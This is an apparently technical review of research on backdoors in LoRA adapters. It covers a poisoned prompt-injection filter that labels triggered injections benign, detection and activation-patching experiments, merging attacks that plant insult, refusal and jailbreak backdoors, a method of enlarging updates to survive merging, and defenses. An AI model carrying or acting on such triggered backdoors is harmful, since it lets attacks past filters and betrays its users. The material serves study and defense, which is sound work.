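To find out what the adapter had learned, Lelle put each of 42 phrases in front of the test injections. The phrases included other RFC citations, citations of other technical standards with the same structure, and phrases unrelated to the trigger. Lelle repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same poisoned data, and on Qwen adapters trained with a second trigger, a longer claim of an administrator's authorization that ends in a short code.

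| Phrase in front of the injection | Qwen 1.5B, 25 examples | Qwen 1.5B, 50 examples | Llama 1B, 25 examples (two runs) | Qwen 1.5B, second trigger, 25 examples (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase used in training | 100% | 100% | 90%, 97% | 72–90% |
| Other RFC with a section number | 92% | 96% | 21%, 26% | 1–3% |
| RFC without a section number | 81% | 90% | 22%, 27% | 1–3% |
| Other technical standard with a section number | 20% | 17% | 43%, 48% | 0–2% |
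| Other technical standard without one | 16% | 18% | 54%, 59% | 1–3% |
| Legal citation | 3% | 5% | 45%, 48% | 0–2% |
| Section number alone | 3% | 5% | 23%, 27% | 0% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 3% | 19%, 22% | 1–2% |

Almost any RFC citation triggered the backdoor in the first Qwen adapter, while similar citations mostly didn't. Removing the section number made little difference. The backdoor on this model therefore responds to more than its exact trigger, but it mostly depends on the word "RFC". Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because one compact rule seemed easier to fit into a low-rank update than a specific string of words.

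Every poisoned example began with the same words, so "RFC", "8472" and "per" each predicted the wrong label as well as the complete phrase did. Training would have favored a narrower trigger only if the data had also contained injections with similar citations and correct labels. Without them, the training process and the base model determine which part of the phrase acts as the trigger.

The Llama adapters show that the base model can change the outcome a lot. In the two runs in the table, injections beginning with lowercase "per" got through 89 to 96% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for those beginning with other words. The full citation in capitals worked only 5 to 8% of the time. One of the random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85 to 90% of the time. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Lelle's explanation is that Llama's first token for "perfunctory"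 is the same "per" that opens the trigger. This is plausible, but it is based on one phrase. In a third Llama run, the backdoor only partly worked, succeeding 27 to 30% of the time.

Messages that begin with "per" are much more common than messages that begin with an RFC citation. So even with identical poisoned data, the Llama filter would miss more injections written without the backdoor in mind. Neither an attacker nor a defender who knew the trigger could have predicted this from the training data alone.

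The second trigger was more selective but less reliable, succeeding 79.4% of the time on average on the main test. In one run, the full phrase worked on 82% of injections. Changing either the code at the end or one verb lowered that to 78%, and putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated phrases had almost no effect. Lelle suggests that the model relied on several words together because the phrase had no single rare word. But the two triggers also differ in length and meaning, and with one example of each we can't tell which difference mattered.

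Lelle also proposes that the RFC adapters memorize the complete phrase at first and shift to the single word as the number of poisoned examples grows. With 15 examples, the exact phrase worked on 25% of injections and other RFC citations on 16%. The rates were 53% and 26% with 20 examples, and 100% and 92% with 25. However, these rates come from only one adapter at each count, and they could arise without such a shift. Suppose any RFC citation pushes the filter toward "benign", and the exact phrase pushes slightly harder. When both pushes are weak, the exact phrase may flip many messages that other citations don't, so it succeeds much more often. Once both are strong enough to flip nearly every message, both rates approach 100%.

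### Finding the backdoor by trying phrases

Defenders can use the leak beyond the exact trigger to look for the backdoor. Lelle's behavioral detector tries 21 phrases on the test injections and subtracts the average success rate from the highest. In a clean filter no phrase should stand out, so this gap should be close to zero. Lelle set the alarm threshold at the highest gap among four clean adapters, 0.025, which corresponds to between one and two test messages. A second statistic is the average success rate over all the phrases.

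When the list included any RFC citations, both statistics separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even if the list omitted the exact trigger. When it included none, the gap missed 5 of the 30 and the average missed 4. The missed adapters were all trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few to implant a reliable backdoor.

The second trigger was harder to find because its backdoor leaked less. When the list contained no similar phrases, the gap was 0.019 to 0.031 for the three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one. The average did slightly better, with two poisoned adapters above its threshold and the third right on it.

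Lelle considers this detector the study's most portable result because the same thresholds correctly classified the tested 7-billion-parameter Qwen adapters and all four tested Llama adapters. But each of those tests included only one clean adapter. When a threshold is set at the highest of four clean values, a fifth clean adapter of the same kind has a one in five chance of exceeding it. In the second-trigger experiment, the original threshold would have flagged the clean adapter, which had a gap of 0.031 on a longer list of phrases that included the trigger.

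Lelle also tried STRIP, an older test that mixes suspicious inputs with random harmless text. The test relies on the assumption that a backdoored model will keep giving the attacker's answer despite the mixing, so its predictions should be unusually certain. The poisoned adapters were less certain than the clean ones, and Lelle concludes that the assumption fails for this kind of classifier. But Lelle wrongly describes the poisoned adapters in this comparison as saturated. Each was trained on only 15 poisoned examples, and at that level the trigger works about a third of the time. We would expect a half-learned backdoor to give uncertain answers.

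### Tracing the trigger through the model

A developer who knew where the backdoor acted might be able to inspect that part of the adapter more closely. Lelle looked for the location with activation patching, which runs two models on the same input, copies some of one model's internal values into the other, and checks whether the second model's behavior changes.

The two models were Qwen2.5-1.5B with a clean adapter and the same base with an adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples. The poisoned filter let through 73.3% of 30 injections containing the trigger. Lelle then replaced the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighboring layers with those from the clean run, and repeated this for all 25 positions.

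| Matrix patched | Lowest attack success | Layers | Positions that brought it below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-projection (feed-forward) | 3.3% | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |
| Gate (feed-forward) | 10.0% | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Value (attention) | 46.7% | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |

Patching the down-projection in layers 18 to 21 reduced attack success to one injection in 30. Lelle concludes that the backdoor acts through the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers, and that the attention value matrices aren't involved. The first conclusion has good support for this pair of adapters, but the second is too strong, since patching the value matrices lowered attack success from 73.3% to 46.7% at one position.

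The comparison also favors the down-projection. It is the last matrix in a feed-forward block, so replacing its output replaces everything the block adds to the residual stream, including the gate's effect. The value matrix is only an early step in attention. Attention's output matrix would have been a fairer counterpart, but Lelle didn't patch it, and didn't test the query and key matrices either.

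Patching also doesn't show which part of the adapter's weight change causes the behavior, because the patched feed-forward outputs depend on inputs from earlier layers, which the adapter has also changed. Only attention can carry information from the trigger at the start of the message to the position where the model outputs its label. The base model's attention may already do this, or the adapter may have strengthened it. Finding out would require switching off the adapter's attention updates and its feed-forward updates separately.

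The experiment doesn't give users a way to repair the adapter either. It required a clean adapter for the same task, and Lelle measured only whether the trigger still worked, not whether the patched filter still labeled other messages correctly. The backdoor and the legitimate classifier were trained into the same matrices A and B, so removing the whole adapter removes both.

### A mark in the size of the updates

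Lelle's other detector uses only the weights. For each of the adapter's 196 products BA, it calculates the typical size of an entry, which is the square root of the average squared entry. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, and it is high when the adapter has changed some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes under a second and doesn't require running the model. Since the calculation leaves out the scale s, scores can only be compared between adapters trained with the same scale.

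At 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.0. Clean scores ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and poisoned scores from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴. The gap between the groups is only about a third as wide as the range of the clean scores, so a few more clean adapters could easily have made the groups overlap.

It is also unclear what the score detects. Adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score, although their triggers didn't work. The adapter with 10 examples scored higher than the average for adapters with 15 or 20. Perhaps the score reflects the difficulty of fitting contradictory data, since the poisoned set contains the same injection twice with opposite labels. If so, ordinary labeling mistakes might also raise it. Lelle didn't test this by training adapters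 on wrongly labeled examples without a trigger.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC fell to 0.65 with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The random seed had come to have a larger effect than the poisoning. Adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.27 × 10⁻⁵ however many poisoned examples were used, while those with the same number of poisoned examples but different seeds differed by up to 0.64 × 10⁻⁵. Poisoning may still change the weights in a regular way, but a user who downloads one adapter has no clean copy with the same seed to compare it with.

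The score also failed for Llama 3.2 1B (AUC 0.56), but several other statistics worked, including the average size of the updates. That test had three clean and three poisoned adapters, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would give the three poisoned adapters the highest values one time in 20. Lelle tried 19 statistics. They overlap heavily, so they aren't 19 separate chances, but success with a statistic chosen afterward is weak evidence. The results at ranks 8 and 32 are more convincing because the original score again separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. However, each rank needed its own threshold, since the rank-16 threshold flagged no adapters at rank 8 and all of them at rank 32.

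### A detector that reads only attention

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from weights alone. The first version, from February 2026, reported 97% accuracy on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The revised version reports 100% on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

The detector examines the updates to four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at layer 21. Singular value decomposition splits each update into directions and gives the strength of each. The detector uses these strengths to compute the largest one, its share of the total, how evenly the rest are spread, and the overall size of the update. It also computes a fifth number, kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are extreme. After calibration on labeled adapters from the same model family,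 the detector combines all of these numbers into one score.

The reasoning is that a backdoor is a simple rule connecting a trigger to a response, so it should show up as one unusually strong direction. Lelle tested the same idea and calls it "decisively rejected", because several measures of concentration had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. But one of Lelle's measures supports it, because the strengths in the feed-forward updates were less evenly spread in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92 at 1.5 billion parameters.

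The adapters in the two studies covered different matrices, which explains most of the apparent conflict between a perfect detector that reads only attention and a backdoor that acts through the feed-forward blocks. By default, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters on only the four attention matrices of a single layer, so any backdoor those adapters learned had to be in attention. Lelle's adapters covered both attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer. The 100% result therefore doesn't contradict the patching experiment, because it doesn't show where a backdoor would form if training could also use the feed-forward blocks.

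A detector can also work without examining the weights that cause the behavior, as long as poisoning changes the weights it does examine. In Lelle's adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning increased the size of the attention updates by 0.4 to 1.4% and of the feed-forward updates by 1.9 to 2.9%. The average size of the attention updates detected poisoning with an AUC of 0.90. Attention updates can therefore reveal poisoning in an adapter that has both parts, but the signal is weak, and at 7 billion parameters the same measure had an AUC of only 0.61. An attacker can also train an adapter that has only feed-forward matrices, which would leave an attention-only detector with no weights to examine.

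Confining the update to one layer probably makes the backdoor easier to see, because a change that Lelle's adapters could spread over 196 matrices has to fit into four. The choice of layer also matters. On a separability scale from 0 to 1, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the rank at layer 21 had a smaller effect, with scores between 0.61 and 0.79.

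The response the attacker chose may also explain part of the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a payload of words related to "HACK". They listed the 20 tokens most favored by the strongest direction of the output matrix's update and recorded the rank of the first payload word, or 21 if none appeared. Clean adapters averaged 21, and poisoned ones averaged 20.35, 9.59 and 4.75 when 1%, 3% and 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The backdoor evidently caused at least this part of the mark, because it grew with the share of poisoned examples. Lelle's attacker wanted the answer "benign", which a clean filter also has to produce regularly, so the same inspection would probably find nothing unusual.

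At 1% poisoning, though, the payload was almost never readable, so the detector must have used something else to identify those adapters. It may have picked up differences in training unrelated to a backdoor. The clean adapters were trained on varied datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't state which datasets they used for the poisoned ones. If the two groups differed in subject, answer length or amount of data, a classifier could separate them perfectly without detecting any backdoor. Testing on the held-out adapters wouldn't reveal the problem, because they came from the same collection and had the same two types of trigger.

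A smaller reason for caution is that the first version of the paper includes a worked example of a poisoned adapter whose figures can't describe a real matrix. The largest singular value is 8.5, which is 92% of the sum of the singular values, so the sum is about 9.2. The Frobenius norm (the overall size of the update) is listed as 12.3, but it can never exceed that sum. The figures may have been only an illustration.

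Lelle's experiment controlled better for the effects of training data. The clean and poisoned adapters came from the same 546 messages with the same settings, and the only planned difference was the handful of poisoned examples. The mark in the weights was small in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and almost disappeared in the larger one. The obvious next test is to run the attention detector on adapters matched this way. If it still found nearly all the poisoned ones at 7 billion parameters, its statistics would be better than Lelle's. If it didn't, the choice of training data would probably explain much of the 100%.

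## A backdoor trained once and merged into other adapters

Lelle's attacker had to plant the backdoor while training the adapter that would carry it, so infecting ten useful adapters would take ten training runs. With merging, an attacker could instead train one adapter that holds only the backdoor, then add it to adapters that other people have already published. This works only if the backdoor and the useful behavior interfere little with each other after the merge.

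Many publicly available adapters could be infected. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted 1,836 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face on 8 May 2025, and between 783 and 896 for each of three other popular models. A search of the whole site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results.

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether each adapter in a random sample of 80 public adapters matched its stated base model and whether its update was large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed. They warn that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

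### Two behaviors in one adapter

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as *LoRATK*, examined where a backdoor is located inside a useful adapter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a coding adapter and a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B and made infected versions of each. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when it answered questions about OpenAI, and the other made it speak negatively about Joe Biden. The triggers were ordinary topics that a user might raise by chance, rather than secret phrases.

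With the infected mathematics adapter, 92.5% of answers about OpenAI mentioned Amazon, compared with none for the clean adapter. The infected adapter scored 29.9% on a mathematics test, the clean one 30.2% and the base model 27.7%. For the other backdoor, GPT-3.5 rated the positivity of answers about Biden from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 76.2 to 31.8.

Liu and colleagues then deleted one part of each infected mathematics adapter at a time:

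| Part deleted | Answers mentioning Amazon | Positivity about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95.0% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90.0% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75.0% | 63.3 |
| Attention output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35.0% | 68.7 |
| Clean adapter, for comparison | 0% | 76.2 |

Deleting the feed-forward part had the largest effect on both backdoors and did not hurt performance on mathematics. The two trimmed adapters scored 30.5% and 30.8%, slightly above the clean adapter. The training included nothing to keep the backdoors separate from the mathematical ability, but the backdoors depended heavily on matrices that the mathematical ability didn't need. Someone who suspected an adapter of carrying such a backdoor could remove most of it by deleting the feed-forward part, without knowing the trigger.

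But the separation was far from complete. The Amazon backdoor still worked 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues write that deleting the other parts had a much smaller effect, but this is true only of the Amazon backdoor. Deleting the value part restored 71% of the lost positivity about Biden, deleting the attention output part 61%, and deleting the feed-forward part 83%. These shares add up to more than 200%, so this backdoor must have needed several parts working together, rather than a separate portion being held in each.

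The test also ran in only one direction. To show that the mathematical ability was in the attention part, Liu and colleagues would have had to delete that part and measure the mathematics score. The clean adapter and the base model differ by only 2.5 points, so such a test would need many questions to give a clear result.

### What a second adapter does to the backdoor

People often combine adapters to get several skills at once, so Liu and colleagues merged each infected adapter with a clean one for the other subject.

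| Infected adapter | Clean adapter merged with it | Answers mentioning Amazon, before and after | Positivity about Biden, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Coding | 92.5% → 80% | 31.8 → 45.4 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 85% → 55% | 29.7 → 60.0 |

The backdoor persists when other adapters are present, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but the coding adapter lost much of its effect. They put the coding result in an appendix and describe it as similar to the one for mathematics. All the Amazon rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 test questions. If there were 40, the mathematics adapter dropped from 37 answers to 32, which could be chance, and the coding adapter dropped from 34 to 22, which probably wasn't.

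The merging formula in the paper adds the factors of the two adapters and then multiplies the sums. This keeps the infected adapter's product at full strength and adds the cross terms described earlier. The weakening must therefore have come from the cross terms, the clean adapter's own update, or both, rather than from dilution of the infected adapter.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these causes. It scales the second adapter's matrix product to the same size as the first's, then mixes the two with weights λ for the second and 1 − λ for the first. In one case, the second adapter is random, which controls for the effect of mixing in an untrained update. Without such a control, we can't tell why the coding backdoor weakened more than the mathematics one.

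Liu and colleagues also tested a defense. They trained a defensive adapter on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger and merged it with the infected mathematics adapter. Mentions of Amazon fell from 92.5% to 75%, and positivity about Biden rose from 31.8 to 48.0. But merging the infected adapter with the clean coding adapter, which had not been trained on the trigger, had given 80% and 45.4. Much of the defensive adapter's effect may therefore have come from merging with any other adapter, and a control would have helped to test this. Doubling the defensive adapter's training data weakened the backdoor considerably more but did not remove it. The defense also requires knowing the trigger, and users who download an adapter normally don't know it.

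The backdoors also partly survived a change of base model. When Liu and colleagues attached the infected adapters to Llama-2-chat, a safety-trained version of the model, the mathematics adapter still inserted Amazon in 60% of the relevant answers and the coding adapter in 15%. This matters in practice because 66% of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues could load were mismatched with their base model.

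In a small test in the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues also trained an adapter on a backdoor alone and merged it into the clean mathematics adapter with no further training. Amazon appeared in 90% of the relevant answers, almost as often as when they had trained the backdoor in. The backdoor meant to make answers about Biden less positive lost about 44% of its effect, with positivity falling only to 51.3.

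### One backdoor adapter and ten tasks

The 2025 paper tests the merging attack on a much larger scale, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The useful adapters cover eight commonsense reasoning tests, which share one set of training data, plus a medical exam (MedQA) and a programming test (MBPP). One backdoor makes the model insult the user, another makes it refuse ordinary requests, and a third makes it comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking).

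Before merging, the backdoor adapters worked almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues compared backdoor adapters that covered the same matrices as the useful adapter with ones that covered only feed-forward matrices. In the results below, each test message contained one of three triggers, and the backdoor scores are averages over the three backdoors.

| Model and task | Task score before merging | Task score after, feed-forward backdoor | Backdoor score after, feed-forward backdoor | Task score after, same-matrix backdoor | Backdoor score after, same-matrix backdoor |
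|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| Llama, medical | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% | 60.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama, programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 18.6% | 96.4% |
| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral, medical | 60.0% | 42.2% | 99.0% | 15.0% | 95.7% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3% | 14.5% | 98.9% | 2.0% | 91.8% |

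On Llama, the feed-forward backdoor worked in nearly all cases and lowered the scores of the commonsense and medical adapters by less than three points, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice. The programming adapter lost about a fifth of its score on Llama and more than half on Mistral. A user who compared that adapter with its advertised performance would have good reason to discard it, even without suspecting a backdoor.

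Training the useful adapter further on the backdoor data did more damage than merging, lowering the commonsense average on Llama to 41.3%. Almost all of that loss came from two of the backdoors. With an adapter on the query and value matrices, further training on jailbreaking left the score at 86.2%, while training on insults lowered it to 9.3% and training on refusals to 3.7%. These two scores probably fell because the model began to insult people or refuse even without a trigger. A high attack success rate is therefore poor evidence of a working backdoor when the task score has collapsed.

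The jailbreaking scores need similar caution. They count any answer that doesn't match a refusal, so nonsense could count as a success. A model that had lost all its safeguards would also score close to 100%, with or without the trigger. Liu and colleagues found that parts of the trigger set off the other two backdoors only about 4% of the time, but they give no such figure for jailbreaking. The insult and refusal scores are better evidence of how well a triggered behavior works after merging.

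### Where the two adapters overlap

*LoRATK* repeats the deletion test on an adapter that holds only the insult backdoor and covers all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1. Liu and colleagues tried all 30 ways of deleting one to four of its five parts. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in the 15 combinations that kept the feed-forward part and never in the 15 that removed it. This result is much clearer than the one from 2024, when 35% of the effect remained. But the adapter held only the backdoor this time, so the comparison doesn't show that backdoors trained together with a task have become easier to remove.

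Attention matrices can also hold a backdoor. Adapters that covered only attention matrices learned these backdoors almost perfectly, as did the attention-only adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. When an adapter covers both attention and feed-forward matrices, training seems to place the backdoor mainly in the feed-forward ones, which fits Lelle's patching experiment.

The scores for the separate backdoors show what happened to each kind of adapter after merging. These are for Llama and the commonsense tasks:

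| Matrices in the useful adapter | Insults, same-matrix backdoor | Refusals, same-matrix backdoor | Insults, feed-forward backdoor | Refusals, feed-forward backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 11.0% | 14.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Query, key | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Query, key, value | 4.5% | 24.0% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| All attention matrices | 96.0% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 42.0% | 42.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |

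Jailbreaking stayed at 97% or higher in every case, so the averages in the earlier table overstate how well the other two backdoors survived in shared matrices. The 55.3% average for commonsense on Llama combines 100% for jailbreaking with about 31% for insults and 35% for refusals.

In the first four rows, the feed-forward backdoor shares no matrix with the useful adapter, so merging them just means attaching both. No cross terms arise, and the backdoor's weights are unchanged. The two can still affect each other through the activations that pass between layers, but evidently they rarely do so enough to matter. These rows therefore show that the backdoor and the task can coexist in one model, but not that the backdoor would still work if merging diluted its weights.

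A merged backdoor can reduce task performance even when it and the task adapter modify different matrices. The refusal backdoor, which shared no matrix with the query-and-key adapter, lowered that adapter's commonsense score from 86.7% to 57.6%.

The last row is a harder test because both adapters change the feed-forward matrices. It is also the most common case, since 558 of the 796 LoRA adapters listed for Llama-3.1 covered both kinds of matrix. The feed-forward backdoor still scored about 90% or more, but Liu and colleagues gave it extra weight in this case. The figures therefore don't show how well it would work in an equal merge.

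On Mistral, when the useful adapter covered all the matrices, extra weight did not let the attack keep both behaviors near their original levels for any of the three subjects. On the commonsense tasks, the average backdoor score was 37.0%, close to what we would expect if only jailbreaking had survived. The backdoor survived for the other two subjects, but the medical score fell from 61.1% to 48.2% and the programming score from 34.6% to 4.7%.

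Sharing matrices doesn't always weaken a backdoor. Backdoors survived well when both adapters covered all four attention matrices. Including the attention output matrix may have made these backdoors stronger, because it writes directly to the residual stream, while the query, key and value matrices act only within attention. But adding the feed-forward matrices to both adapters cut the scores by more than half, which this explanation doesn't predict.

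On a third model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the feed-forward backdoor scored about 1% when the useful adapter covered only attention, and about 98% when it covered the feed-forward matrices too. We would expect the opposite if overlap were the problem. Liu and colleagues describe the Qwen results as consistent with their other findings and don't explain the 1%. In one case, another method they list with the same components scores 99%. They ran each experiment only once, and an error in training or merging seems at least as likely as a real difference between the models.

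### How much weight the backdoor gets

Liu and colleagues varied the merge weights on Llama, using the commonsense tasks. With both adapters at full weight, the feed-forward backdoor averaged 91.4% and the task 84.9%. Halving both weights lowered the backdoor score to 66.6% but raised the task score slightly, to 86.7%. With the same-matrix backdoor, halving the weights lowered the average from 45.1% to 34.0%, about what jailbreaking alone would give.

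Too much weight weakened the backdoor as well as the task. When the feed-forward backdoor had twice the weight of the useful adapter, the backdoor fell to 63.7% and the task score to 64.8%. An update that large probably disrupts the model's ordinary processing, which the backdoor also needs to produce a recognizable insult or refusal. An attacker who wants to keep both behaviors therefore has a limited range of usable weights, and the range seems to differ between models. Liu and colleagues gave the backdoor adapter more weight on Mistral than on Llama, which may partly explain why the tasks suffered more on Mistral.

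Users also choose weights when they merge downloaded adapters, and a cautiously low weight could weaken a backdoor by accident. Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 70.7% to 60.3% when they merged the adapters at full weight, but was 70.5% at half weight. If one of the four adapters had contained a backdoor, using half weight to preserve the mathematics score would probably have weakened the backdoor too.

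The nominal weight can be misleading, however, because adapters differ in size. The updates that Aharon and colleagues merged had total sizes of 1.1, 1.6, 1.7 and, for the mathematics adapter, 16.6. With equal weights, the mathematics adapter changed the model about ten times as much as the next largest. A backdoor in a large adapter could therefore survive a merge that gives every adapter the same weight.

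### Defenses against a merged backdoor

Liu and colleagues tested several defenses, some of which assume more knowledge than a user would normally have.

The first test measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The infected adapters raised it from 7.88 to 8.16 on average. This gap is too small for a filter that judges one answer at a time, since ordinary answers would often differ by more.

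Another defense was to merge the infected adapter with a safety adapter trained to reduce harmful output. The infected adapter had a weight of 0.6 and the safety adapter 0.4. The average backdoor score fell only from 99.6% to 90.6% for the medical adapters and from 99.6% to 98.5% for the programming ones. Liu and colleagues say that most of the improvement came from the insult backdoor. If the medical adapters' entire nine-point drop came from that backdoor, its score fell by about 27 points, which is a worthwhile reduction. But the safety adapter did little against the refusal and jailbreaking backdoors.

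Liu and colleagues also considered checking which matrices an adapter covers. Merging a feed-forward backdoor into a query-and-value adapter produces an unusual combination, typically shared by fewer than ten harmless adapters, so a platform could reject these files with few false alarms. The check would miss backdoors merged into the many adapters that already cover every matrix, and the researchers built a variant of the attack that always has the common layout. On Llama, the variant kept about the same backdoor and task scores as the simple merge, so checking layout alone offers little lasting protection.

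The deletion tests suggest that removing the feed-forward part of any adapter from an unknown source would be a stronger defense. If the attacker added that part to an attention-only adapter, removing it would restore the original exactly. If the original adapter used its feed-forward part, the user would lose whatever it had learned there. Any backdoor in the attention matrices would also remain. Liu and colleagues didn't test this defense on their merged adapters.

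*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent defense that works without changing the adapter's weights. It computes the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, once for the trusted base model and once with the suspect adapter attached. It then steers the later layers mainly along the base model's direction while the adapter runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the average success rate of five jailbreaking backdoors from 73.7% to 40.2%, and the score on school mathematics fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%. Further training on clean data, pruning and a third existing defense left attack success between 71.7% and 75.0%.

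This is a real improvement, though the backdoor still worked in two cases out of five. Huo and colleagues trained their backdoors into the adapters along with the task, so the defense may perform differently on merged ones. The defense works by strengthening the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and there is no obvious reason why that would stop a backdoor that makes the model refuse too much.

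### When merging dilutes the backdoor

In *LoRATK*, the attacker merges the models and can choose weights that suit the backdoor, but an attacker who uploads a model for someone else to merge can't choose the weights. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this second case with image classifiers. One attacker and five honest users each fine-tuned the same pretrained model on a different set of images, and a seventh party merged the results. The attacker wanted the merged model to assign a chosen label to any image with a trigger.

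An existing attack succeeded about 98% of the time when the attacker used full fine-tuning, but far less often with a low-rank adapter:

| Attacker's training method | Success on the attacker's own kind of images | Success on another user's kind of images |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 46.8% | 30.4% |
| Rank 8 | 57.3% | 35.3% |
| Rank 16 | 58.6% | 41.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.6% | 98.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that the low-rank updates were too small to have much influence on a sum that includes five much larger updates. At rank 8, the attacker's weights had moved 5.3 units from the pretrained model, compared with 129 after full fine-tuning.

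Yin and colleagues countered the dilution by subtracting a clean low-rank model from the poisoned one and enlarging the difference before uploading the result. Success rose to between 95% and 100% with three of the four merging methods they tested. This supports their explanation, since enlarging the difference would not have produced a backdoor that training had failed to implant. It also suggests that the backdoor was separable from the task in a different sense than in *LoRATK*. They didn't need to know which matrices held the backdoor, because subtracting a model that shared the task left mostly the backdoor.

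They also report that scaling up the weights of the whole poisoned model reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, and take this as evidence that the attacker has to isolate the malicious part. But their formula for this test also scales up the pretrained weights, which would probably break any network. Scaling up only the poisoned update would have been a fairer comparison.

The fourth merging method, AdaMerging, learns a separate weight for each model. The enlarged attack succeeded between 71% and 90% of the time against it, so the choice of weights again made a difference. When the five honest users also trained low-rank adapters, however, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time even against AdaMerging, because their smaller updates interfered less with the backdoor.

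The same change should make the attack easier to spot. Honest models in the main experiment were 61.8 units from the pretrained model because their owners had used full fine-tuning, so a moderately enlarged backdoor, at 34.6 or 57.0 units, didn't stand out. If honest low-rank updates are about as small as the attacker's was before enlargement, an update of 35 units would be several times larger than the honest ones. Yin and colleagues note that a simple distance check might catch an attacker who enlarges the backdoor too much, but they only discuss comparisons with fully fine-tuned models. The check could be much more useful on a platform that shares mostly adapters, although it would also flag large harmless ones, like the mathematics adapter in Aharon and colleagues' merge.

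## Interference between merged adapters, and a suppressed behavior that returns

The merging attacks added a backdoor to models that had none. A merge could also bring back a deliberately suppressed behavior. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) reports a merged model that writes out its reasoning even when told not to. That behavior is harmless, but an implanted behavior might return in the same way.

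### Reasoning that comes back

Qwen3-14B, the base model in this study, belongs to a family of models that write out their reasoning between two special tags before answering. Zou trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B on material from MedicalGPT, a public repository for training medical language models. Zou trained one on ordinary medical text (domain pretraining) and the other on requests paired with responses (instruction tuning). Both had rank 16 and covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

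If P is the pretraining adapter's update and S is the instruction adapter's, the merged weights are

W + tP + (1 − t)S.

Zou tested t in steps of 0.2 from 0, where only the instruction adapter is active, to 1, where only the pretraining adapter is active. Zou claims that the instruction adapter suppresses the reasoning, but doesn't say that the adapter's training responses contained only final answers. The prompt explicitly banned reasoning.

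The leakage rate is the share of responses that contain at least one marker of reasoning, such as the tags, "Step 1:", "Thought:" or "let's think". Because it measures wording, it would include a treatment plan that begins with "Step 1:" and miss reasoning that uses none of the markers.

As t rose, the merged models began to write the reasoning tags even when the prompt forbade them. Zou reports that leakage was 3 to 15 times as high in merged models as with the instruction adapter alone. But this figure uses the model at t = 1, where the instruction adapter has no weight, so neither side of the comparison is a mixture. The text and tables give no leakage rate for any value of t in between. Zou also attributes the range to eight model families, but describes adapters for only one model. The detailed results for the eight families come from models without any fine-tuning:

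| Model without an adapter | Plain prompt | Mild request not to show reasoning | Strict ban that names the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98–99% | 1–2% | 64–72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95–97% | 84–89% | 85–91% |
| Gemma-4B | 15–17% | 3% | 1–2% |
| Llama-8B | 9–14% | 1–2% | 0–2% |

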